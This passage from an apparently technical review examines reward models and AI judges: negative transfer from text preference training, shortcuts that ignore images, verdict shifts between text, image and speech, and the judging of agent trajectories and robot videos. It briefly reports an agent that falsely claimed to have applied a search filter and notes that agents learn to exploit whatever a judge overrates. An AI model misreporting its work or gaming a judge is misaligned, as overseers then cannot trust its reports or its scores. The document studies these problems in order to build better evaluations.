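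The selection works as follows:

1. Train the judge briefly on 5,000 examples from the two datasets involved.
2. Compute the gradient for each example and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances.
3. Measure the *optimal transport distance* from each candidate to 5,000 examples from the next training phase, and take the average. This distance is the lowest total cost of rearranging one distribution into another, where moving an amount of 0.3 over a distance of 2 costs 0.6.
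4. Keep the candidates with the lowest averages.

The method selects examples by working backwards through the three training phases. It first picks captioned examples that fit the image preferences, then text examples that fit those captioned examples. The text came from UltraFeedback, which has 340,000 preference pairs, and the image preferences came from 83,000 pairs in RLAIF-V. In tests of different amounts, 20,000 text examples worked better than 40,000, and 10,000 captioned examples worked best.

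The table compares several versions of the judge with one trained only on image preferences, the baseline used to define negative transfer. Each judge either picked the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B or supplied the reward for training that model by reinforcement learning (RL). Lower is better for hallucination, measured on the AMBER benchmark, and higher is better for the LLaVA-Bench score.

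| Training of the judge | Hallucination, best of 8 | LLaVA-Bench, best of 8 | Hallucination, RL | LLaVA-Bench, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image preferences only | 29.0% | 73.6 | 29.1% | 72.8 |
| Full RoVRM | 23.9% | 82.0 | 23.4% | 78.3 |
| Without selection | 25.1% | 80.6 | 32.2% | 75.2 |
| With a text collection focused on helpfulness | 26.6% | 79.3 | 32.7% | 75.8 |
| Without the text phase | 26.7% | 71.3 | 35.0% | 73.0 |
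| All three kinds of data mixed together | 31.1% | 74.1 | 38.5% | 68.0 |

The full method improved all four measures. Mixing all the data together made three of them worse than training on images alone, although the data came from the same sources, so the order of training matters a lot. Unselected text still raised the general LLaVA-Bench scores, but under reinforcement learning it also raised the hallucination rate above the baseline, which a developer who checked only LLaVA-Bench would have missed.

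Reinforcement learning probably exposed more problems because the model being trained adapts to the judge's mistakes. With best-of-eight selection, the judge can only choose among answers the model already gives. General text preferences can't be the only cause of the extra hallucination, since the version without the text phase also hallucinated more. That version's captioned examples may have contributed.

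The choice of distance measure also affected the score. With best-of-eight selection, optimal transport scored 82.0 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 78.9 for cosine similarity and 77.2 for choosing examples at random. Two other distance measures scored slightly below random choice.

A human evaluation was consistent with these scores. Two evaluators preferred answers obtained with RoVRM to those obtained with the image-only judge 60 times to 35 with best-of-eight selection and 69 times to 38 after reinforcement learning, not counting ties. Text training also reduced the need for image labels. With it, 5,000 image pairs gave results comparable to those from all 83,000 without it. Using no image pairs gave worse results, particularly in reinforcement learning.

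*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) sorts about fifty remedies into four families, and RoVRM combines two of these families. Its selection step estimates how similar the source is to the target, and its caption phase resembles *distant transfer*, which links two dissimilar domains through an intermediate domain.

### Shortcuts in the wording

A judge may also do well on image questions without learning to use the images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained each judge on one of three collections of preferences about images and tested it on all three. The judges averaged 91.4% on new examples from the collection they had trained on and 68.1% on the other two.

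| Training collection | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Accuracy, same collection | Accuracy, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | Ratings by GPT-4V | 59.8% | 87.1% | 79.3% |
| POVID | Errors inserted into good answers | 31.5% | 100.0% | 53.9% |
| RLHF-V | People's corrections of model answers | 67.8% | 87.0% | 71.3% |

Li and colleagues then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on the familiar collections fell by only 1.2 points on average. The judges could predict most preferences from the wording alone, using what the researchers call *text-only shortcuts*. In POVID, for example, the inserted errors often added details unrelated to the question, so a judge could learn to reject any answer with such details without checking the picture.

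Length is another possible shortcut. A judge that learned from POVID to prefer shorter answers would be right on only about a third of the pairs in RLHF-V. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the judges that saw no images lost little accuracy, so they must have relied mostly on subtler patterns. More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem, since increasing the VLFeedback training set from 3,000 to 79,000 instructions raised accuracy on the other collections by only half a point.

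To measure how much a normal judge depends on shortcuts, researchers trained a second judge on the same data without images. They used it to divide each unfamiliar test set into pairs it got right and pairs it got wrong. The normal judge, which could see the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the second judge got wrong than on the pairs it got right. Some of that difference would exist without any shortcut, because ambiguous or mislabelled pairs are hard for both judges. The two judges also started from the same weights, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

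These judges all trained on image preferences, so text-only training can't have caused their shortcuts. Still, the result gives reason to worry about text-trained judges, which learn every preference from wording and are never penalized for ignoring a picture. Training on image preferences may not be enough to fix this, since a judge can learn shortcuts from them too.

The attention mechanism may make the problem worse. A language model weights each earlier token by comparing a *query* vector with that token's *key* vector. In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between the distributions of image keys and text keys in three multimodal models. The distances ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, compared with at most 0.09 within one medium. They argue that the queries match text keys better because the model learned its queries mainly from language. If the mismatch lowers the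 attention score of every image token by 2, each one gets e^(−2), or about 14%, of its former weight relative to the text. This effect doesn't cancel when the judge compares two answers, unlike the constant offset in a linear judge. Zheng and colleagues' evidence is a correlation, and they didn't test judges.

### Training on the pairs where the shortcut fails

Li and colleagues reduced the reliance on shortcuts by giving more weight to pairs that the wording alone can't decide. They train two copies of the judge side by side, one with images and one without. If L is the loss of the copy with images on a given pair and L_t the loss of the copy without them, the pair's weight in training the first copy is:

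weight = L_t / (L + L_t)

Suppose the copy with images gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.80, for a loss of 0.22. If the copy without images also gives 0.80, the weight is 0.5. If it gives only 0.30, its loss is 1.20 and the weight rises to 0.84. If it gives 0.95, its loss is 0.05 and the weight falls to 0.19. The judge therefore learns most from pairs where the image helps identify the preferred answer. After training, the developer discards the copy without images, so running the judge takes no extra compute.

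This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters also improved on unfamiliar collections, by 6.4 and 6.8 points.

Reweighting also helped when the judge was used to choose answers. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 73.3 on LLaVA-Bench. When the ordinary judge trained on POVID picked the best of 64 answers, the score dropped to 69.6. The reweighted judge brought it to 73.8, only slightly above the score without selection. When the judges were trained on RLHF-V instead, reweighting raised the score from 73.1 to 79.6.

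Developers can't apply this method directly to ordinary text preferences, because there is no image to remove. They might be able to use captioned questions instead, showing one copy of the judge the caption and the other only the question and answers. Li and colleagues say developers can adapt the second copy to other kinds of shortcut, but they didn't test this version.

### How many labels does it take to detect negative transfer?

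To find out whether text training helped, a developer can run the versions of the judge from before and after training on the same image pairs. Pairs on which both versions agree don't affect the difference in accuracy, so the developer needs labels only for the rest. The table gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the versions disagree on 20% of pairs.

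| True difference in accuracy | Labels if the developer labels every pair | Labels if the developer labels only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 30 |
| 5 points | 620 | 125 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 780 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, the developer needs about twice as many. These figures apply to one kind of judgment at a time. The RoVRM results show that text training can improve general quality and increase hallucination in the same model, so an average of the two effects could be near zero.

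Published benchmarks are often too small to detect modest harm. Jin and colleagues found that training on a mix of media generalised significantly better across tasks than training on one kind of data, but that overall gain could hide mild negative transfer on a few tasks. Their benchmark has only about 400 pairs per task. If two judges disagree on 20% of them, a test of that size would miss a true 5-point difference about 40% of the time.

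## Do models reach the same verdict when the same content changes form?

Models often change their answers when the same content is presented as a picture or recording instead of text. On factual questions, the best models now change relatively few answers, and models trained to reason lose less accuracy than others. Moral dilemmas can produce much larger changes. In one experiment, several models nearly stopped responding to the number of lives at stake once the dilemma appeared as a picture. Researchers have run fewer experiments on evaluative tasks, mostly with older models, so we know less about how a current model would behave as a judge.

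### Pictures of text

Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of that text, and split between the two. Their benchmark, REST, combines exam questions and school mathematics with newly written systems of equations that no model could have memorised. Each model also had to transcribe the image. The main results include only the questions it transcribed perfectly, so misread words can't explain a changed answer.

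DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny gave the same answer in all three forms on only 6.6% of questions, while GPT-5-mini did so on 90.7%. Most models did best with text, but InternVL3-14B was slightly more accurate with images on the exam and mathematics questions.

Accuracy alone would not have shown many of these changes. On the equations, Mistral-Small was right 60.7% of the time with text and 62.0% with images, but it gave the same answer in all three forms only 41.3% of the time. Sometimes it switched from one wrong answer to another. A pairwise judge that can't declare ties has only one possible wrong verdict for each pair, so its flip rate could be lower than these figures suggest.

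More consistent models also tended to have more similar internal vectors for matched texts and images. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) points out that such comparisons cover the whole representation, including parts that don't encode the answer.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines why seven models lose accuracy when questions are shown as images instead of text. Some of the models wrote much less reasoning when given images. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters per answer with text and 32 with images, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.7%. The researchers also classified 5,245 errors from all seven models. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1% of errors with text and 16.7% with images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed.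 This suggests that the models still had the knowledge but skipped the working.

Five of the seven models lost less than a point on GSM8K or did better with images, so the problem isn't universal. Changing the font moved accuracy by up to 38 points, and fonts that looked handwritten caused the largest losses. GPT-5.2 answered 77.3% of questions about scientific papers correctly with images of the original pages and 51.9% with plain text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models tend to favour a passage shown as an image over the same passage as text.

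### Teaching a model to copy its text answers

Sun and colleagues largely closed the gap with *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from its own output:

1. Give the model questions as text and keep the reasoning that leads to correct answers.
2. Pair that reasoning with an image of the same question.
3. Fine-tune the language model to produce the reasoning from the image, leaving the image encoder unchanged.

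This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images from 30.7% to 92.7% without lowering its accuracy on text. Also keeping the reasoning that led to wrong answers lowered accuracy by only about a point. Training on mathematics helped with other subjects too, raising InternVL3-8B's accuracy on images of questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, from 33.9% to 68.0%.

Developers could use the same method to train a judge to give consistent verdicts across media. Those verdicts wouldn't necessarily be accurate, because people's verdicts, unlike the answers to mathematics problems, can change with the medium. The images in this experiment also contained only text, so the result doesn't show that the method would help a judge interpret a scene.

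### Pictures in place of words

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced individual words with pictures of what they describe. In one MMLU question, for example, pictures replaced "cards" and "aces", while the surrounding words stayed as text. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures. All 42 models lost accuracy, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and 19.6 on average. Nine models that the researchers studied more closely lost an average of 13.5 points with one picture and about 20 with more.

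The table gives results for some of the newest models and a few others, with losses calculated before rounding.

| Model | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with pictures | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 92.6% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 91.4% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2% | 88.7% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8% | 80.8% | 12.0 |
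| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.2% | 57.1% | 21.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.7% | 29.4% | 47.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 1.6% of the questions as text and 7.4% with pictures, so between 5.8% and 9.0% of its answers changed.

When Hua and colleagues restored the original words and added blank white images of the same size, accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only result, so longer input didn't cause the losses. They also replaced each word with an image of the printed word. For seven of the nine models, this lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7.0 points, and most of the loss appeared only with real pictures. Those models could read a word in an image but had more trouble identifying the right concept from a picture.

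Some of the loss may come from unclear pictures. Two people matched 213 of the pictures to concepts, choosing from four options each time, and were correct 92% and 89% of the time. If one picture in ten were unclear and these were spread evenly, about 38% of questions would contain at least one, although many of these wouldn't affect the answer. The size of the loss also depended on which model the researchers used to filter questions. They kept only questions that this model answered correctly both as text and with captions in place of the pictures. When they switched the filtering model from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash's loss rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, but the ranking of the nine models stayed the same.

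Additional training on text alone increased Qwen2-VL-7B's loss from 23.2 to 26.8 points, while training on the same examples with pictures swapped in reduced it to 16.7. The examples were general instructions, not preferences, but the result is relevant to text-trained judges because it adds to the evidence that text training can weaken a model's use of images.

### Moral dilemmas in three forms

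*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind on an evaluative task. Yang, Xu and colleagues built a program that generates moral dilemmas and used it to create 84,240 samples. Each sample is a video-game-style scene with a description of the dilemma printed in the picture.

The program can change one factor while holding the others fixed. In 2,105 samples, only the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed varies. Another 71,895 vary one feature of the people or animals involved, such as age or profession, and keep the numbers on each side equal. The remaining 10,240 vary several factors at once in the trolley problem. Yang and colleagues also varied whether the harm was a means to an end or a side effect, whether the decision-maker used direct force, and whether they benefited.

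Six models had to say yes or no to taking the action in three modes:

- In text mode, the model gets only a short written description.
- In caption mode, the model first describes the picture in detail and transcribes the text in it. It then decides from what it wrote, without the picture.
- In image mode, the model decides directly from the picture.

The caption is also text, but it adds details that the short description lacks, such as the setting. A change in verdict from text to caption mode therefore suggests that the added context made the difference, and a further change from caption to image mode suggests that the visual input did.

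In text mode, Llama-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one life for every ten sacrificed, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten for every one. In image mode, it acted 30% to 35% of the time whatever the ratio. At least 20% of its verdicts must therefore have changed between text and image mode at the worst ratio, and at least 25% at the best. Most models responded similarly in caption mode and text mode, so the extra context alone had little effect.

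LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted in about 10% of cases in text mode and in nearly all cases in image mode, again regardless of the ratio. Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini also became much less sensitive to the numbers in image mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main exception and responded to them about as strongly in both modes.

The models' moral constraints also changed. The table shows how a factor changed the odds that a model would act, calculated from Yang and colleagues' regression results.

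| Model and factor | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B, harm is a means to an end | −34% | −21% | +6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, harm is a means to an end | No significant effect | −2% | +16% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, the decision-maker benefits | −16% | −5% | +58% |

On the regression's logarithmic scale, about 38% of Llama's shift occurred between text and caption, and 62% between caption and image. The added context therefore contributed to the shift, although it had little effect on how the model responded to the number of lives.

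Models in text mode also preferred to save humans over animals, children over the elderly, and civilians over criminals. In image mode, nearly all such preferences shrank towards zero. Some of these changes might be welcome, since the models had also favoured women over men and the poor over the rich.

In the trolley samples, however, the characters' features accounted for 58% of the measured influence on Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions in caption mode and 95% in image mode. The share for the number of lives fell from about 22% to less than 5%. Because these are shares of a total, the characters' share can rise even if their actual influence doesn't.

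Yang and colleagues compared each model's verdicts on the same dilemmas in different forms, but they didn't compare the models with people who saw both forms. People also make different choices in written and virtual dilemmas, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. But a model is hard to defend as a judge in any medium if its verdict barely depends on whether an action saves ten people or kills them.

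### Intuition or unused details?

Yang and colleagues explain their results with dual-process theory from psychology, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They suggest that pictures activate something like intuition in the models, while text leads to deliberation. A simpler possibility is that the models can read the relevant details in a picture but give them less weight than the same details in text.

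The first explanation is harder to support because the prompts in all three modes instructed the model to answer only yes or no. The model therefore had no more room to reason in writing in text mode than in image mode. For the same reason, the shorter written reasoning that Sun and colleagues observed can't explain this result.

Misreading doesn't explain the main result either. In the samples that varied the number of lives, Llama's transcriptions were 99% similar to the printed descriptions. Misreading could have affected other results. Yang and colleagues state that all models exceeded 95% similarity, but their detailed figures for the trolley samples are 84% for Llama and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, partly because refusals counted as failures.

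A model that can transcribe a number on request may still fail to use it when asked for a verdict. In the REST results, models likewise changed their answers to equations they had transcribed perfectly. Equations involve no moral intuition, which favours the simpler explanation. LLaVA's results might have an even simpler cause, a tendency to answer "yes" to questions about pictures. Researchers could test this by rewording the question so that "yes" means not acting.

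Some of the difference between caption and image mode may also come from the caption prompt rather than from vision. The prompt asked the model to describe the consequences and the moral conflict, so the model had written part of the analysis before it decided. The caption prompt doesn't affect the comparison between text and image mode.

Yang and colleagues also argue that pictures bypass safety training, citing a drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals. But Gemini refused about 1% of the time or less in every mode, and it was one of the most consistent models. So few refusals can't explain the shifts in the other models.

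A fourth mode could help separate the explanations by showing the printed description on a blank background, without the scene. If a model's verdicts still didn't reflect the numbers, the problem would be how it uses text inside images. If they reflected the numbers again, the scene was probably interfering.

### When the decisive evidence is in the picture

In the dilemma experiment, the description included the decisive numbers. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which the picture itself can change the verdict. It paired 8,444 pictures with 21,977 written actions, usually several for each picture. Three people rated how acceptable each action was on a scale from 1 to 5 and recorded whether they had relied on the text, the picture or both. For about 82% of the actions, the majority relied at least partly on the picture.

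One action is accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger after feeling overheated. The action might sound dangerous from the text alone, but the picture shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight. People rated the action as neutral and said they used both the text and the picture.

The main test compares two actions for the same picture whose average human ratings differ by at least one point. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, ranked 53% to 62% of these pairs correctly, with half credit for ties. An individual human rater agreed with the other two on 71.8% of pairs. Every model scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on a more common ranking measure, which doesn't focus on these comparisons and would have hidden the problem.

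The models were 4 to 12 points less accurate when people had relied on different sources for the two actions than when they had used the same source for both. Accuracy was close to chance when the verdict on one action depended on the picture alone and the verdict on the other depended on the picture and text together.

Park and colleagues also examined the models' written explanations. In 54% to 79% of the cases where people had relied at least partly on the picture, the explanation either rested on the text alone or lacked adequate support. Many of these explanations described the picture correctly but didn't use it to reach the verdict. The percentages are approximate, because another model classified the explanations and agreed with human checkers only 71.5% of the time. A more direct test, in which the researchers replaced the picture with a grey patch, supports the finding. The rating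 often stayed the same, even when the explanation had seemed to depend on the picture.

These results make it less likely that pictures generally overpower text. Models neglected numbers printed in a picture in the dilemma experiment and visible circumstances in this one. They may use information better when it comes as text, which would explain both results. But models sometimes made the opposite error in their explanations, treating visual evidence as necessary in 18% to 44% of the cases where people had relied on text alone.

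### Chat answers read and heard

Verdicts on the content of chatbot answers seem to change less when the answers are spoken. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) converted about 7,800 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena into synthetic speech. They asked models to judge only the content and choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the original human votes. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

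| Judge | Original text | Speech | Automatic transcript of the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.3% | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 56.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.8% | 55.0% | 51.8% |
| Typhoon2-Audio | 44.4% | 42.9% | Not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9% | 32.9% | Not tested |

The differences between text and speech are only 0.7 to 2 points. Transcribing the speech first didn't help, probably because the transcripts contained errors.

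Manakul and colleagues don't report how many verdicts on individual pairs changed. GPT-4o-Audio's two accuracy figures are compatible with a flip rate anywhere between 1.7% and 87.1%, though the true rate is probably much closer to the lower end, since the same model judges the same words. Any measured flip rate would need a baseline, because GPT-4o-Audio's verdict was unstable on about 10% of pairs when the researchers changed only the order of two spoken answers.

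The human votes came from people who had read the answers, so the experiment tests whether a judge still matches readers' preferences when the answers are spoken. It doesn't test agreement with listeners, who sometimes prefer a different answer. All the models tested for length bias favoured the longer spoken answer when people had voted for a tie.

### Do larger models and reasoning help?

Within a model family, larger models were more consistent on REST. The share of questions that got the same answer in every form rose from 64.6% to 84.7% between the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 32.9% to 78.4% between the 2- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3. In the dilemma experiment, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was also more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter version.

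Size helped less on TokenSwap, where ten times as much training compute reduced the accuracy loss by only about 2.8 points. In the LLaVA-OneVision family, the loss grew with size, from 16.2 points for the smallest model to 45.8 for the largest. But the smallest model had less accuracy to lose, since it scored only 40.9% with text and guessing would score 25%.

Training a model to reason made a clearer difference. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Qwen3-VL-8B allows a fairer comparison because its ordinary and reasoning versions share the same architecture and size. The ordinary version lost 21.1 points and the reasoning version lost 12.0. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step didn't have the same effect. It reduced the loss by about 3 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL but increased it by about as much for the 4-billion-parameter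 version. All the models on REST also received such a prompt, and many were still inconsistent.

Moral judgments that depend on a picture show little sign of the same improvement. In *MM-SCALE*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked actions about as accurately as Qwen3-VL-8B, and prompts to reason step by step didn't reliably help. These prompts often led models to give two actions the same rating, which earned only half credit.

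These experiments don't directly measure the leading models of late 2026, since the newest model they name is Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The later models probably lose less accuracy on factual questions, because recent reasoning models did much better on TokenSwap. The *MM-SCALE* results give no comparable reason to expect better moral judgments about pictures.

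## Do text-trained judgments carry over to actions?

General-purpose models can judge many records of an agent's actions, but they often pass attempts that failed. On robot videos, judges trained on robot data mostly beat general models until late 2026, when a general model that described each video in words before judging it overtook them. None of these experiments compares a judge before and after preference training on text alone, so they give only indirect evidence about text-trained judges. When a judge is used to train an agent, the agent also learns to do whatever the judge overrates.

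### What a trajectory adds

A judge sees the whole written answer, but an agent's trajectory may not show whether the agent succeeded. If an agent books a restaurant table, the confirmation page is good evidence, but only the restaurant's system shows whether the booking exists. If the restaurant cancels the booking an hour later, the trajectory won't show that.

An agent can also fail because of one early mistake, such as opening the wrong customer's account at step 3, even if it does everything else correctly. The screenshot that shows the mistake may be one of hundreds. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes sending whole trajectories to a judge in single requests of about 500 megabytes, which worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

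An agent's side effects are hard to list in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* gives the example of an agent that buys a warranty when the user wanted only the product. The paper's judge, the Universal Verifier, therefore checks separately for unrequested actions after scoring the criteria it wrote before seeing the attempt.

A judge trained on text has learned to assess words, but an agent's own commentary is weak evidence of what it did. In one *AgentRewardBench* case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as successful.

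### Judges of web and computer use

None of the 12 judges in *AgentRewardBench* exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge marked as successful were failures. Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. The table shows how the results varied with what the judge saw of the final web page. In the table, an accessibility tree is a text outline of the page's contents, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge marked as successful.

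| Judge | View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, earlier method | Written caption | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, earlier method | Screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3, a text-only model | Accessibility tree | 67.7% | 79.0% |
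| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |

Replacing the screenshot with a caption made almost no difference overall, but it lowered precision from 61.2% to 56.0% on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on what things look like. Llama 3.3, which can't process images, came within about 2 points of GPT-4o's precision, so text is often enough to judge web tasks. But GPT-4o mini lost less than 4 points of precision when it was given nothing from the final page, so it was probably relying heavily on the agent's actions and commentary.

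Later work reduced false passes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. The table shows how often each judge passed failed attempts and rejected successful ones, according to human labels.

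| Judge and model | Failures passed, internal set | Successes rejected, internal set | Failures passed, external set | Successes rejected, external set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

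Running the two earlier judges on a newer model made them stricter, but it also made them reject more successes. The Universal Verifier, using the same model, agreed with people more closely than either judge did on both the internal and external sets. The external set is the fairer test because the developers had repeatedly adjusted their design to fit the internal labels. But the external set's annotators saw the Universal Verifier's criteria before deciding, which may have raised their agreement with it.

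People miss failures too. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

Checking the software directly can be more reliable than asking a model to look at it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model using the same checklist matched them on 95. Some runs looked roughly correct on screen, but the underlying data was wrong.

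Such programs also make mistakes. In *AgentRewardBench*, the official checks had 83.8% precision but passed only 55.9% of successful attempts, partly because they required exact wording. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet to look for such errors in 150 trajectories. The models disagreed about the verdict or its cause in 74 of them, which people then reviewed.

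Judges can do much better when the criteria are explicit. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge given a list of criteria for each task agreed with people on 97% of 100 trajectories from mobile phone agents. Each trajectory had only one human annotator.

### AgentJudgeBench: a new task that stays in text

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on tool calls, the structured commands that an agent sends to other software. Each of 3,808 tasks gives a request and a list of tools, and a model has to plan which tools to call, with what inputs and in what order. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions, and the harder versions are vaguer but have the same correct plan. Five models wrote plans and six judged them. The judges read only text, so the benchmark changes the task but not the medium.

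Each judge gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how fully the plan covered the request. A program scored the same plans by comparing them with the correct ones. *Alignment* is 100 minus the average difference between the judge's score and the program's, in percentage points. If the program gives 0.8 and the judge gives 1, alignment is 80%. Every judge scored the plans once with the correct plan as a reference and once without.

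The table averages the published results over all judges and plan writers. The last column shows the alignment a judge would get by giving every plan full marks, which equals the plans' average score.

| Difficulty | With reference | Without reference | Full marks for every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Medium | 85.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Hard | 80.9% | 78.6% | 75.5% |

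The judges beat this trivial strategy by at most about 5 points. On hard tasks, giving full marks to every plan from Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote the best plans, would score 84.5%, and the best judge without a reference scored 84.6%. The reference helped on hard tasks but made no difference on average across the three difficulty levels.

Alignment fell for two judges when they were given the reference plan, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges followed the reference too closely and marked down other valid plans. When the judges were given a reference from a different task, Gemini's alignment on medium and hard tasks was exactly the same as with the correct reference. It should have fallen sharply if Gemini had compared each plan with the wrong reference. The result fits better with the explanation that having any reference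 made Gemini stricter.

Without the reference, agreement between pairs of judges rose from 79.1% to 92.6%, mainly because the prompt made full marks the default. If two judges each give full marks to a random 95% of plans and the same lower mark to the rest, they agree about 90% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose, from 0.42 to 0.56, so the judges may have noticed some of the same obvious errors in the plans. Together, the agreement and kappa figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 64% to 83%. Combining all six judges' marks did no better than using the best single judge, so the judges probably also made many of the same mistakes in marking.

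Changing the default mark to 0.5 raised alignment on hard tasks by at most 1 point for the three best plan writers but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest, so a generous default does more harm when more plans are wrong.

Prometheus-2 is the closest in this experiment to a text-trained judge, since its developers trained it specifically to evaluate written answers. Its alignment ranged from 57% to 69%, below the full-marks strategy for every plan writer and difficulty. Evidently, a judge that evaluates prose well won't necessarily evaluate tool calls well.

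Reasoning mattered much less here than it did for Flex-Judge. Turning off reasoning in one judge, QwQ-32B, changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. In a check of 120 hard tasks, human annotators agreed with 92.7% of the program's marks overall but only 82.5% of those for tool inputs.

### From general models to robot reward models

Training a robot by reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt, which developers traditionally assigned by hand or computed with a separate program for each task. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues proposed using existing vision-language models as reward functions *zero-shot*, meaning without training them on the task. Later work found that these models often give high scores to failed attempts.

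Training on robot data can reduce such errors. *RoboReward* compares models on a five-point progress scale. Training lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average error from 0.892 to 0.665 points and the 4-billion-parameter version's from 1.032 to 0.845. GPT-5 mini had an average error of 0.691 without this training, close to that of the trained 8B model.

Most available robot videos show successful attempts, so the researchers created failures by pairing the videos with different instructions or cutting them short. When trained without these artificial failures, the smaller model had an error of 1.450, which was higher than before training. Even data from the right medium can make a model less accurate if it contains too few kinds of failure.

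Training a judge to compare attempts also helped. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained one version of a judge only to estimate progress in successful attempts and another also to choose the better of two attempts. It then used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The comparisons raised tau from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The preferences came from known differences between the videos, not new human labels. A network without vision-language pre-training scored only 0.01 on the same data, so a judge's general training matters too.

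Liang and colleagues also tested how well judges detect failures in 100 attempts, 70 of which failed. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a banana | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Move a mouse | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Pour pebbles | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fold a towel | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
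| Pull out a tissue | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Put down a spoon | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stir a pot | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Robot training clearly helped on most tasks, but the absolute scores are less impressive than they look. Labelling all 100 attempts as failures would score 0.82 overall if failure is the class to detect.

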